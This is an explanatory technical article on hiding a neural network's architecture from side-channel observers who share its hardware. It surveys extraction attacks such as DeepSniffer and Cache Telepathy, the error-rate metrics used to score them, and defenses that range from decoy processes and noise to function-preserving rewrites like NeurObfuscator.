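# Obfuscating neural network execution to hide a model's architecture from side channels

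## What a co-located observer can read, and how a defense is scored

A neural network running on a computer has side effects that other programs on the same machine can measure. It keeps the processor busy for a certain time, moves data to and from memory, and displaces other programs' data from the cache, the small fast memory close to the processor. Such an effect is a side channel if an outsider can infer something private from it. Side channels can reveal a network's architecture, which is the types, order, connections and sizes of its layers, but not its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Obfuscating the execution means changing how the network runs, without changing its answers, so that anyone who measures the side effects infers the wrong architecture.

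The outsider is usually a co-located observer, a program or another customer on the same machine who sees these side effects but not the model's files or weights. This situation is common in cloud computing. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026) point out in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* that platforms such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure share processors and GPUs (the graphics chips that do most neural network arithmetic) among many users, and that an attacker can take timing and cache measurements on them without breaching the hardware's isolation.

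Owners want to hide the architecture partly because designing and tuning it takes a lot of expert work, which a competitor can skip by reading it off a shared machine. They also want to hide it for security, because an attacker who knows the architecture can use it to train a substitute model, find slightly altered images that fool the substitute, and try those images on the original. *DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used the architecture it extracted to raise the success rate of such images from 14.6–25.5% to 75.9%. More recently, *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extracted layer and attention-head details of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from a GPU's power draw and temperature, with ordinary user privileges. The architecture is still less valuable to an attacker than the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a defense for GPU memory,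 excludes timing attacks between tenants from its threat model because they reveal only coarse properties, such as a model's size or architecture, and so are much weaker than weight theft.

### Layers, channels and convolutions

A layer is one step in a network's calculation. It takes in a block of numbers, transforms it and passes the result to the next layer. In an image classifier, the first block is the picture, usually three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Later layers have many more channels, each recording where in the picture some learned pattern occurs.

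A convolution layer produces its output channels by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, over its input. At each position, it multiplies a filter's weights by the input numbers they cover and adds up the results. Each output channel needs a separate filter for every input channel, so a layer with $c$ input channels, $j$ output channels and $k \times k$ filters has $k^2 c j$ weights. For example, a layer with 64 input channels, 128 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 73,728 weights. If each input and output channel is 112 numbers wide and 112 high, the layer does about 925 million multiplications, and its input has about 0.8 million numbers and its output about 1.6 million.

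These quantities make the side channel work. The amount of arithmetic grows with the product $cj$, the input data with $c$, and the output data with $j$. An observer who can estimate how long the layer ran and how much data it moved therefore has, in effect, several equations in a few unknowns.

Other layer types leave different marks. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the DeepSniffer work, lists the common types. A fully connected (or linear) layer, like a convolution, computes weighted sums. A ReLU layer replaces negative numbers with zero, and batch normalization rescales its input; both output exactly as much data as they take in. Pooling shrinks the grids. Add and concatenate layers merge the outputs of two or more earlier layers, which lets a network have shortcuts and branches.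 VGG, a family of classifiers that appears in most of the experiments, is a plain chain of layers. The ResNet family has shortcuts, and Inception has parallel branches.

### From Python code to a trace

A programmer typically describes a network layer by layer in Python, and software then turns this description into instructions for the GPU. *NeurObfuscator* (Li, He et al., 2021), the first attempt at this kind of obfuscation purely in software, describes the process for TVM, an open-source compiler for neural networks.

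The Python framework first converts the code into a graph whose nodes are operations and whose edges show which result feeds which operation. The compiler then optimizes the graph by computing anything that depends only on constants in advance, removing duplicated calculations, and fusing several operations into one GPU program. For example, it can fuse a convolution, an addition, and a ReLU so that the intermediate results don't have to be written to memory and read back.

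Next the compiler picks a schedule for each operation. A schedule is a way to divide and order one layer's computation on the hardware, such as how large a tile of the image each group of GPU threads processes at a time. TVM's tuning module, AutoTVM, searches through many schedules for a fast one. The compiler then outputs a series of GPU kernels, which are programs that the host computer launches on the GPU. Each kernel usually computes one layer or several fused operations.

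Layers and kernels do not correspond one to one. Many systems use cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of ready-made kernels, instead of a compiler like TVM. The version that Hu and colleagues used had seven convolution algorithms and selected among them at run time. One convolution layer could become more than ten kernels, and a typical network could become 65 to 1,500. The observer works from a trace, the sequence of measurements collected during one run, and even finding where one layer ends and the next begins is difficult.

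The trace hardly changes from one run to the next, which helps the observer. The compiled program and layer sizes are fixed, and a different input image changes the values in the calculation but not how many there are. Some systems are exceptions because they skip multiplications by zero, so their timing depends on the input. Li and colleagues tested whether AutoTVM's search adds randomness. They ran it on one convolution with 200, 400 and 800 search trials and got the same schedule each time, with nearly identical clock cycles, memory reads and cache use. This makes sense because every search looks for the fastest schedule.

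Hu and colleagues saw more variation with PyTorch and cuDNN, where the kernels that implemented a layer could differ between models and even over time for the same model. But the layers always ran in an order that followed from the network's graph. Even in Inception, the GPU finished one branch before starting the next.

Recent hardware has not removed this regularity. An NVIDIA GPU gives the programs sharing it turns of up to about two milliseconds. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran an unprivileged program that only timed how long another program's turns lasted. While the other program trained one of 20 known image classifiers, its turns formed patterns that recurred from iteration to iteration and differed between classifiers. Across three generations of GPU, their software identified the right classifier with an average F1 score (a combined measure of missed and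 false identifications, where 100% is perfect) of 94.8% when they had already profiled the training images and 94.0% when the images were new.

This is a narrower task than recovering an unknown architecture, because the software only had to choose among 20 candidates and it observed a whole pass of training, while most of the obfuscation literature is concerned with a single inference. When the number of other programs on the GPU kept changing, the F1 score fell as low as 50.16%. So the network's own execution is regular, but other programs running on the same machine can make it harder to observe.

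### The general shape of the attack

Attacks on the architecture mostly follow the pattern set by DeepSniffer. The attacker first profiles known networks by generating thousands of random ones, running them on the same type of GPU as the target's, and storing each trace with the true layer sequence. Hu and colleagues used 8,500 random networks. This works because hardware, drivers, libraries and frameworks are standard products. The attacker can own the same ones, which will transform the attacker's examples in the same way as the victim's network.

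The attacker then trains a predictor to turn a trace into a layer sequence. Individual kernels are ambiguous. When Hu and colleagues classified each one separately from its time and memory traffic, they got about 30% wrong, and more than half wrong in deeper networks. The surrounding layers help resolve the ambiguity because network designers follow common patterns. A convolution often precedes a batch normalization and a ReLU, for example, and a fully connected layer rarely comes directly after a convolution. DeepSniffer borrows a method from speech recognition, where software uses the surrounding words to interpret an unclear one. It uses an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, to find the most probable layer sequence as a whole.

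Finally, the attacker estimates the dimensions of each layer. One layer's output is the next one's input, so a good estimate for one layer constrains its neighbors. Hu and colleagues estimated the amount of data entering and leaving most layer types with up to 98% accuracy, but they settled for a set of channel numbers consistent with the measurements instead of trying to find the exact ones.

DeepSniffer mainly considers an attacker with physical access to a device who monitors the connections between processor, GPU and memory. The experiments emulated this with the performance counters of an NVIDIA K40. A co-located program would normally see less, so the results are best read as what an observer with very good measurements could do.

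### Layer error rate and dimension error rate

To score an attack, or a defense against it, researchers compare the recovered architecture with the true one. For the sequence of layers they use the layer error rate, or LER:

$$\mathrm{LER} = \frac{ED(L, L^*)}{|L^*|}$$

Here $L$ is the recovered sequence, $L^*$ is the true sequence and $|L^*|$ is its length in layers. The edit distance $ED$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other.

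Suppose the true network is

convolution, convolution, pooling, linear

and the observer recovers

convolution, pooling, pooling, linear, linear.

Replacing the second convolution with pooling and inserting a linear layer at the end turns the true sequence into the recovered one. No single edit can do this, so the edit distance is 2 and the LER is 2/4 = 0.5.

By this measure, DeepSniffer did well against undefended networks. Hu and colleagues report an LER of 0.020 for VGG-16, 0.040 for ResNet-34 and 0.068 for the 152-layer ResNet. The LER was higher for two networks with more complicated connections, at 0.117 for Inception and 0.132 for NASNet-large. In the ResNet-34 example that they print in full, DeepSniffer recovers every convolution and makes only a few mistakes involving batch normalization and ReLU near the end.

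The name "error rate" suggests a scale that ends at 1, but LER has no upper limit. An observer who recovers nothing, an empty sequence, scores exactly 1, because every true layer counts as one deletion. To score higher, the recovered sequence has to be longer than the true one. Take the four-layer network again and suppose the observer recovers

convolution, convolution, concatenate, convolution, convolution, concatenate, pooling, convolution, linear.

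The observer's sequence contains all the true layers in the right order, with five extra layers mixed in, so the edit distance is 5 and the LER is 1.25. This observer scores worse than the one who learned nothing, even though deleting the five extra layers would give the exact answer. When all the true layers survive in order, the LER equals $|L|/|L^*| - 1$, so a defense can push it past 1 just by making the sequence more than twice as long as the true one.

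Li and colleagues report an LER of 2.44 for an obfuscated ResNet-18, which they equate to 44 edits, so the true sequence must have had about 18 labeled layers. The edit distance between two sequences can't exceed the length of the longer one, so the recovered sequence had at least about 44 layers, and at least about 26 of the edits were insertions. The same score could come from a recovered sequence of 62 layers that includes all 18 true ones in order, or from one of 44 layers that doesn't match the true one anywhere. In *NeuroUnlock*, an attack on obfuscated networks, Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2022) write that the LER should be close to 1 or higher for a defense to be safe. That seems a reasonable rule of thumb for an observer who treats the recovered sequence as accurate, but it doesn't guarantee safety against one who knows what kinds of layers the defense tends to insert.

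For the sizes of layers, Li and colleagues introduced the dimension error rate, or DER. If a convolution layer truly has $c^*$ input and $j^*$ output channels, and the observer estimates $c$ and $j$, then

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{|c - c^*|}{c^*} + \frac{|j - j^*|}{j^*}$$

If the observer mistakes a layer with 64 input and 128 output channels for one with 96 and 96, the DER is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The DER has no upper limit because an estimate can be many times too large, though an underestimate adds at most 1 to each of the two terms. Li and colleagues left filter size and stride (how far the filter moves at each step) out of the DER on the grounds that these rarely change.

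### Three levels of leakage

How much an observer recovers depends on what they can measure, and Li and colleagues distinguish three levels. At the lowest, the observer knows only how long each operation took. At the middle level, they also know how much data each operation read from and wrote to the GPU's main memory. At the highest, they also have cache counters, which measure how heavily each operation used the two levels of cache, how much data went through them, and how often the data it needed was already there.

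To measure the error rates without any defense, they built their own version of the attack. They generated 6,000 random networks for 32 × 32 pixel images (the CIFAR-10 format) and profiled them on an NVIDIA GTX 1660. They profiled another 6,000 for 224 × 224 images (the ImageNet format) on an RTX 3090. For each level of leakage, they trained five LSTM predictors of different sizes to recover the layer sequence, holding back a fifth of the networks for validation. To recover the dimensions, they trained random forests, which average the estimates of many decision trees, on about 50,000 traces of single convolutions. The ranges below run from the best predictor to the worst.

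| What the observer measures | LER, small images | LER, larger images | DER, small images | DER, larger images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 0.077–0.126 | 0.178–0.303 | 0.462–0.467 | 0.159–0.160 |
| Time and memory traffic | 0.023–0.100 | 0.027–0.044 | 0.059–0.060 | 0.040–0.041 |
| Time, memory traffic and cache counters | 0.000–0.013 | 0.000–0.004 | 0.014 | 0.023 |

With full counters, the attack is close to perfect. On 20-layer networks, an LER of 0.013 would mean about one wrong layer in every four networks, while an LER of 0.3, the worst result for timing alone, would mean six wrong layers in each network. The gap between full counters and timing alone is also wide for dimensions. A DER of 0.46 could mean mistaking a layer with 64 and 128 channels for one with about 79 and 157.

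Part of the reason must be that time depends on total work. A convolution from 64 to 128 channels and one from 128 to 64 involve the same number of multiplications on grids of the same size, so they are hard to tell apart by timing. Memory traffic distinguishes them because one reads more and the other writes more. This probably explains why the DER falls so sharply once memory traffic is available, and why the cache counters add less after that.

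These figures probably overstate what a real attacker could achieve. The same random generator produced the training and validation networks. When Li and colleagues tested ImageNet models (VGG-19, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2), the predictors without cache counters performed poorly even with no defense, so they evaluated their defense on these models only against predictors with full counters. They also collected the traces with NVIDIA's profiling tool, which runs each kernel repeatedly to get clean readings. They chose this setup to test against the strongest observer, and a real attacker's readings would be noisier.

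Their remote scenario has an attacker without system privileges who reaches the profiling interface by getting the machine to run an older graphics driver. The timing attack of Kim and colleagues needs no such access, but it measures turns on the GPU, a less precise signal than the exact time of every operation. An unprivileged observer on an up-to-date machine probably belongs closer to the first row of the table than to the last, and may belong above the first row.

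### What a defense costs

Any defense that adds or rearranges work slows the network down, and papers measure the slowdown in ways that are not interchangeable.

Latency is the time from giving a trained network an input to getting its output. If the undefended network takes $T^*$ and the defended one takes $T$, the latency overhead is $(T - T^*)/T^*$. Li and colleagues let the user set a budget for this overhead in advance. With a budget of 0.02, a network that normally takes 10 milliseconds can take up to 0.2 milliseconds longer.

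Throughput is the number of inputs a machine processes per second. A GPU that processes eight images together in 10 milliseconds has a latency of 10 milliseconds and a throughput of 800 images per second. A defense can lower throughput without raising latency. For example, dummy work that runs on idle parts of the GPU may not delay any requests, but on a busy server those parts would have processed other customers' requests. Lost throughput can cost a company that runs a popular service more than added latency, so measuring latency overhead on an otherwise idle GPU is not enough to evaluate a defense.

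A network's FLOP (floating-point operation) count is the number of additions and multiplications it performs. The convolution from 64 to 128 channels described earlier needs about 1.85 billion, counting each multiplication and each addition separately. Anyone can calculate the count on paper, and it is the same on every device, but it is a poor guide to the overhead of obfuscation. Li and colleagues found that a convolution, an addition and a ReLU took significantly longer as separate kernels than as one fused kernel, although the arithmetic was the same. They also altered the schedule of one convolution by hand in three ways, none of which changed the FLOP count. One changed the trace with little loss of speed, while another sharply increased clock cycles and memory reads.

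Even two latency figures may not be comparable. Ahmadi and colleagues calculate latency as the total number of GPU clock cycles per inference. A customer also waits for the network connection, the CPU and any other programs using the GPU, so a percentage increase in clock cycles will usually be a smaller percentage increase in the customer's total wait.

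## Decoy processes and added noise, 2018 to 2020

Before Li and colleagues built their obfuscation tool in 2021, other researchers studied simpler ways to mislead an observer, such as running a second network alongside the real one or making the measurements noisy. Both methods are vulnerable because a deployed network repeats the same calculation, so an attacker can observe it many times.

### A small network alongside the real one

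In *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Operating in the Presence of Cache*, Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018) proposed decoys as a defense against their own attack, DeepRecon. The attacker needs only an ordinary program on the victim's machine that uses the same deep learning framework, in this case TensorFlow. Operating systems usually keep one copy of such a library in memory, so all programs that use it also share its code in the cache.

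In a Flush+Reload attack, the attacker picks a function in the library, such as the one that computes a convolution, and removes its code from the cache. After a short wait, the attacker reads the code and times the read. A fast read means that some program called the function in the meantime, which brought its code back into the cache.

DeepRecon monitors ten functions. Eight of them correspond to types of operation, such as convolution, ReLU, pooling and merging, and run once for each such operation in the network. An attacker can therefore use the calls to work out how many layers of each type there are and in what order, but not their sizes. Hong and colleagues ran the attack on an Intel i7-4600M processor and added up the differences between the observed and true counts. For ResNet-50, which has about 172 of these operations, the total error was 2.3 when the attack observed a single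 inference.

However, the observer learns only that a function ran, and not which program called it. Hong and colleagues therefore ran a second program that trained a tiny network, which they call a TinyNet, while ResNet-50 was working. They tried three TinyNets and averaged the results over ten runs:

| Running alongside ResNet-50 | Convolutions | ReLUs | Merges | Total error | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
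| (True counts) | 53 | 49 | 16 | | |
| Nothing | 54.5 | 48.9 | 16.0 | 2.9 | 17.88 |
| 1 convolution | 368.8 | 47.1 | 687.8 | 1,282 | 23.79 |
| 1 convolution, 1 ReLU | 360.0 | 394.0 | 676.0 | 1,612 | 23.85 |
| 2 convolutions, 2 ReLUs, 1 merge | 414.6 | 715.1 | 782.3 | 2,211 | 26.26 |

The error totals are less impressive than they look. Like an LER far above 1, they mostly reflect how much the decoy added.

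Hong and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker, but their data suggest that one could do quite well. The smallest decoy left the ReLU count almost intact, at 47. Of the 13 well-known networks in their study, ResNet-50 is the closest match, with 49 ReLUs, and the next closest has 36. The largest decoy hid the ReLU count, but the observer still counted one max-pooling and one average-pooling layer, a combination found only in the three ResNets among the 13 networks. An attacker who knew which counts to ignore could therefore have narrowed the choice to ResNet-50 with the smallest decoy and to the three ResNets with the largest. Adding pooling layers to the TinyNet would probably hide the pooling counts too. Hong and colleagues also suggest changing the decoy over time, but they didn't try it.

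The decoys raised latency by 33% to 47%, which Hong and colleagues consider reasonable. That increase is large for a commercial service, and it doesn't include the throughput that the decoy takes from other work on the machine. The exact percentages may not carry over to other settings, because ResNet-50 normally takes well under a second on a laptop processor, so the 17.88 seconds probably include something besides inference, such as starting the framework.

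Their other defense, "oblivious model computations", puts the extra work inside the network. One version adds layers at random places, using layers whose outputs have the same dimensions as their inputs. The version they measured uses ResNet-50's shortcuts. A block with a shortcut outputs $x + f(x)$, its input plus the result of its layers, and later blocks use this sum more than once. The program can recalculate the sum for each use instead of storing it. This turns a chain of blocks into several paths, which the program can run in a random order.

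Hong and colleagues did this to the first three of ResNet-50's 16 blocks, so that the program ran seven blocks in their place. The total error rose to only 29, while the time rose to 24.03 seconds, about the same as with the smallest decoy. They did not test this defense against an adaptive attacker either, but the extra calls come from the victim's own process, so an observer can't discard them by working out which program made them. NeurObfuscator, a tool by Li and colleagues, later made dummy operations inside the network a central part of its defense.

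### Random noise in the measurements

Another option is to add dummy reads and writes so that the observer sees the wrong amount of memory traffic. Hu and colleagues tested how much this would weaken DeepSniffer by changing the measurements in traces they had already recorded on the K40 GPU by random amounts. They generated no actual dummy traffic, so the experiment did not measure the defense's runtime overhead.

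The average LER on the randomly generated validation networks was about 0.08 both without noise and with noise of up to 5%. It rose to 0.09 at 10% noise, 0.12 at 20% and 0.16 at 30%. An LER of 0.16 means about three wrong layers in a 20-layer network.

One reason for this robustness is that many layer types differ by much more than 30% in their ratio of output to input. For a ReLU layer, this ratio is 1. If both measurements can be off by up to 30%, the observed ratio lies between 0.54 and 1.86. A typical pooling layer keeps one number out of four, so its true ratio is 0.25 and its observed ratio lies between 0.13 and 0.46. The ranges don't overlap, so this much noise can't make one layer look like the other. When layers do look alike, DeepSniffer can use the surrounding layers to tell them apart.

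The attacker in this test did not adapt to the noise. According to the earlier version of the paper, Hu and colleagues added noise to the validation traces, so the predictor had learned from clean ones. An attacker who expected noise could train on noisy traces or combine several traces of the same network, and would probably do better. Hu and colleagues concluded that noisy traffic was a weak defense. They suggested that fake accesses disguising which layer reads another layer's output would be more promising. Ahmadi and colleagues agreed in 2022, listing memory-traffic noise as low-overhead but unable to prevent extraction.

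### Averaging many traces

Even much stronger noise has a limited effect if it is independent from one run to the next. Suppose that each trace gives the true value plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The variances of independent errors add up, so the sum of $n$ measurements has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ to get the average divides the variance by $n^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/n$. The standard deviation of the average is therefore

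$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For example, suppose an observer wants to know whether a convolution layer has 128 output channels or 120. If each channel is 112 numbers wide and 112 high, the layer writes about 1.6 million numbers in the first case and 1.5 million in the second. The defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 400,000, four times the difference. The observer averages the traces and picks whichever candidate is closer. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the results are:

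| Traces | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of picking the wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400,000 | 45% |
| 100 | 40,000 | 11% |
| 400 | 20,000 | 0.6% |
| 1,600 | 10,000 | less than 1 in a million |

With one trace, the attacker does barely better than a coin flip. But a service that handles 100 requests per second provides 1,600 traces in 16 seconds. Doubling the noise would quadruple the number of traces needed, which would take about a minute to collect. The defender would have to add the extra traffic to every inference, even though the attacker only needs to collect the traces once.

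Real dummy traffic can only increase the total, so its mean is above zero. This offset gives little protection against an adaptive attacker, who can run the same defense on another machine, measure the average traffic it adds and subtract it.

This also applies outside neural networks. *Power Side Channels in Security ICs* (2016), a survey of defenses for cryptographic chips, describes the same quadratic relationship between noise and the number of traces and concludes that added noise is more useful as a supplement to other defenses. *DISARM* (2026), which covers timing leaks in software, rates a timing attack as significantly stronger if the attacker can collect multiple traces of the same program.

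Noise can still be worthwhile if the attacker has little time. It also works better when it is correlated across traces. If another customer's job slows the machine down for an hour, averaging 16 seconds of traces won't remove the effect. This may partly explain why the GPU timing attack by Kim and colleagues did much worse when the number of other programs kept changing.

The defender can also make averaging harder by changing the memory layout between observations. *DR.SGX* (2017) protects programs in Intel's SGX enclaves, which are isolated regions of memory, by repeatedly moving their data to new random locations, so observations from before a move are useless after it. In one encryption benchmark, the attacker could collect at most 34 traces with the same layout, whereas an earlier attack had needed 9,600 decryptions to recover a key. This method is good at hiding which addresses a program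 uses, but it would do less to hide a network's architecture, because moving the data doesn't change how many numbers each layer writes.

More recent work aims to get more protection from the same amount of noise. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025) uses repeated simulations to work out how much noise a program needs, and how often, to keep an attack's success below a chosen level. The program can then add noise only part of the time and lose less speed. The simulated attack ran for 2,500 iterations by default, so a defender would have to repeat the analysis for a longer attack.

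*Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) proposes adding noise designed to fool the attacker's predictor, much as someone might alter an image to fool a classifier. On a neural network accelerator running on a reprogrammable chip, this lowered extraction accuracy significantly more than random noise did. It is less clear how long this advantage would last against an attacker who retrains the predictor on power traces from the protected accelerator.

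### Telling a decoy from the real network

Averaging over repeated runs does not remove a decoy's effect. The counts in Hong and colleagues' experiment are averages over ten runs, and they still include hundreds of extra calls. An attacker has to know something about the decoy to remove those calls.

The smallest TinyNet added about 316 convolution calls per inference. An attacker who has profiled the same TinyNet can subtract 316 from each count to estimate the true number of convolutions. If the number of added calls varied between runs with a standard deviation of 20 (an illustrative figure), the attacker could estimate the true number to within about 20 from one trace, and to within about 1 by averaging 400 traces.

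Recovering the order of the layers is harder because the attacker has to work out which calls came from the real network. But the TinyNet repeats a short cycle of calls, while ResNet-50 makes the same long series in every inference. An attacker who can send queries knows roughly when each inference starts and can align the traces from that point. ResNet-50's calls should then cluster at similar times, while the decoy's should be spread evenly. The decoy also competes for processor time, which shifts ResNet-50's calls a little in each run and makes the clusters less distinct, so the attacker would need more traces or a better way to align them.

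*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) used knowledge of a program's structure to attack the libraries that multiply matrices on ordinary processors. Frameworks commonly turn a convolution into a matrix multiplication, which the library splits into blocks that fit in the cache. By counting the blocks, an observer can estimate the sizes of the matrices, and from these the number and size of the filters. For VGG-16 with the OpenBLAS library, the attack reduced the number of possible architectures from more than $10^{35}$ to 16.

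Yan and colleagues used both Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe, which is much noisier but works without shared memory. In Prime+Probe, the attacker fills part of the cache with their own data and later checks whether another program has pushed it out. As Yan and colleagues explain in the version published at USENIX Security in 2020, the library functions they watched run in tight loops, so genuine activity appears as long clusters of cache misses at regular intervals. They discarded clusters that were too short or irregularly spaced, and still narrowed the possible architectures for VGG-16 to 16 candidates. That noise was accidental, but a decoy whose calls have a different rhythm from the real network's might be just as easy to remove.

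Prime+Probe could not read the simpler loop that Intel's MKL library uses for small matrices. For ResNet-50, this left it with $5.7 \times 10^{15}$ candidate architectures, compared with 6,144 for Flush+Reload.

### Countermeasures in *Cache Telepathy*

Yan and colleagues discussed several defenses but did not build or measure any, so they had no defended network on which to test an adaptive attacker.

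They first suggest removing one of the matrix library's optimizations, with a tolerable loss of speed, because giving up blocks altogether would make the library far too slow. In 2018 they thought removing the optimization would make two of the three matrix dimensions difficult to recover precisely, but by 2020 they wrote that it would only slightly increase the difficulty. Smaller matrices would also help, since the attack gives only a range for dimensions that are small compared with the blocks. This could protect the last few layers of a typical image classifier, but not layers with many filters and large inputs.

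The other suggestions limit what programs share. A cloud provider could give each customer a separate server, but would lose a lot of throughput. It could stop programs from sharing memory pages, which defeats Flush+Reload but not Prime+Probe. Yan and colleagues are more positive about dividing the cache between programs, which some Intel processors already support. The attacker's data would no longer share cache space with the network's, but the network would have less cache and run somewhat slower, and the library would need smaller blocks to fit. They also mention several designs for more secure caches, which they expect to slow programs moderately, but these would first have to be built into commercial processors.

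## Rewriting the network without changing its output, 2021

NeurObfuscator, which Li and colleagues published in July 2021, replaces the network with a different one that gives the same output for every input. The owner then runs only the new network. As in Hong and colleagues' oblivious computations, the extra work runs inside the network's own program. It is the same in every run, so averaging many traces doesn't remove it. An observer with perfect measurements would recover the new network's architecture. Zhou, Ren and Xu (2022) call this architecture the mask in *ObfuNAS*, a later defense that uses several of the same changes.

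The obfuscation depends on the weights staying secret. Several of the changes add copies of existing weights, or layers whose weights are all zeros and ones. Anyone who could read the weights would soon spot these additions, but a co-located observer can't read them. An ordinary GPU kernel takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number, so a layer that does nothing looks like any other layer of its size. On hardware that skips multiplications by zero, that layer would finish fast enough to raise suspicion.

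The tool can make eight changes, at three stages between the Python code and the GPU:

| Change | Stage | What it is meant to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | Python code | Layer sequence |
| Deepening | Python code | Layer sequence |
| Skipping | Python code | Layer sequence |
| Selective fusion | Graph optimization | Layer sequence |
| Widening | Python code | Layer dimensions |
| Filter enlargement | Python code | Layer dimensions |
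| Dummy addition | Python code | Layer dimensions |
| Schedule modification | Scheduling | Layer dimensions |

Branching and selective fusion also affect the dimensions, but Li and colleagues use them only to obscure the sequence, where they have the most effect. A search program chooses which changes to apply to which layers while keeping latency within a set limit.

### Origins in architecture search

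Most of the changes to the Python code come from research on designing networks automatically. Trying out a new architecture normally means training it from scratch, which can take weeks. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, saved much of this time by starting from a smaller network that they had already trained. They worked out weights that made a larger network compute the same function as the small one, and then continued training from there. If $f$ is the original network with weights $\theta$, and $g$ is the new one with weights $\theta'$, the requirement is

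$$f(x;\theta) = g(x;\theta') \quad \text{for every input } x$$

A function-preserving transformation changes a network's structure without changing its output. Chen and colleagues described two, one that widens a layer and one that adds a layer. In one test, they trained an Inception classifier with about 30% of the usual number of weights in most of its layers, then widened it to the standard size. The widened network reached the same final accuracy as a standard network trained from scratch, and did so sooner.

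Later programs used such changes as mutations in artificial evolution. Each program copies a good network, changes it at random, trains it briefly and keeps it if it does well. As *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) explains, a function-preserving mutation leaves the network's accuracy unchanged at first, so the new network needs little training. Li and colleagues drew mainly on the mutations in *EENA* (2019), by Zhu, An and colleagues. Zhu's team trained their initial network for 63 passes through the images but each mutated network for only 15. Their whole search took 0.65 GPU-days, whereas an earlier evolutionary search had used 450 GPUs for a week.

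In architecture search, these transformations only have to keep the network's output roughly the same. Zhu and colleagues add noise of up to 5% to some of the new weights, because two identical channels might otherwise stay identical through later training. Obfuscation doesn't need this noise, which would change the network's answers, because the owner of a finished network doesn't train it any further.

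The two uses also call for different changes. Zhu and colleagues dropped filter enlargement because it was ineffective in their search, but Li and colleagues brought it back because it alters the trace, which is all they need it to do.

### Widening a layer

Widening adds output channels to a convolution or fully connected layer. The new channels are copies of existing ones, and the next layer's weights are scaled down so that the network's output stays the same.

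Suppose that layer $i$ has weights $W^{(i)}_{k,j}$ from input channel $k$ to output channel $j$, and layer $i+1$ has weights $W^{(i+1)}_{j,h}$ from channel $j$ to its own output channel $h$. In a convolution, each of these is a small filter instead of a single number. Let $g(j)$ be the original channel that channel $j$ of the widened layer copies, and let $r_{g(j)}$ be the number of times that this original channel now appears. The new weights $U$ are

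$$U^{(i)}_{k,j} = W^{(i)}_{k,g(j)}, \qquad U^{(i+1)}_{j,h} = \frac{W^{(i+1)}_{g(j),h}}{r_{g(j)}}$$

For example, take a tiny network with two inputs, $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, two channels in the middle and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) = 5$$

$$h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 4$$

$$y = 3h_1 + 10h_2 = 15 + 40 = 55$$

To widen the middle layer, add a channel $h_3$ with the same incoming weights as $h_2$, so that $h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 4$. The old channel now appears twice, so its outgoing weight of 10 becomes 5 on each copy:

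$$y = 3h_1 + 5h_2 + 5h_3 = 15 + 20 + 20 = 55$$

This works for every input because $h_2$ and $h_3$ are always equal. The two weights can differ, so 7 and 3 would work as well as 5 and 5. If the owner had followed Zhu and colleagues and added the full 5% of noise to both copies, the output would have been 57.

Chen and colleagues choose the channels to copy at random. Li and colleagues copy them in order, so a widening factor of 1.25 duplicates the first quarter of the channels. The convolution from 64 to 128 channels in the earlier examples would then output 160 channels, 32 of them duplicates. Its multiplications would rise from about 925 million to 1.16 billion, and its output from 1.6 million numbers to 2.0 million. An observer would also see the next layer read 2.0 million numbers, so both measurements would give the same wrong channel count.

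Li and colleagues say that widening by a factor of $N$ increases memory accesses by about $N - 1$, which would be 25% here. The increase for this layer would be somewhat less because the input doesn't grow. If the GPU moved every number exactly once, it would be about 17%.

Widening needs care in a network more complex than a plain chain. Batch normalization stores separate settings for each channel, and as Chen and colleagues point out, each copied channel must keep the original's settings as well as its weights. Otherwise the copy would combine one channel's weights with another's scale, and its output would match neither channel's. If a later layer concatenates two layers' outputs, widening one of them shifts the position of the other's channels, and the next layer's weights have to shift to match. A ResNet shortcut adds two layers' outputs channel by channel, so both need the same channels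 duplicated in the same order.

Zhou and colleagues use a simpler version of widening, in which every weight leading into a new channel is zero. The channel then always outputs zero, so the next layer's weights on it can be random. This works as long as no operation between the two layers makes the zeros nonzero, as the shift in batch normalization could.

### Splitting a layer into branches

Branching divides one layer into smaller ones that together do the same calculation. The owner can divide a convolution $W * X$, where $X$ is the input and $W$ is the weights, in two ways.

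Output-wise branching gives half of the output channels to each branch. Let $U$ be the filters for the first half and $V$ those for the second half. Then

$$W * X = \mathrm{Concat}(U * X,\; V * X)$$

The output stays the same because each output channel has its own filters and doesn't depend on the others. In *NeuNetS*, which describes an IBM system for designing networks, Sood, Elder and colleagues (2019) point out that this is the same operation as before and adds no weights.

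Input-wise branching gives half of the input channels to each branch. If $A$ and $B$ are the two halves of the input, and $U$ and $V$ are now the weights that apply to each half, then

$$W * X = U * A + V * B$$

This holds because a convolution sums contributions from all its input channels, and a sum can be calculated in two parts. Li and colleagues say in their text that the input has to be sliced, but their formula applies both branches to the whole of $X$. Ahmadi and colleagues give the sliced form used here.

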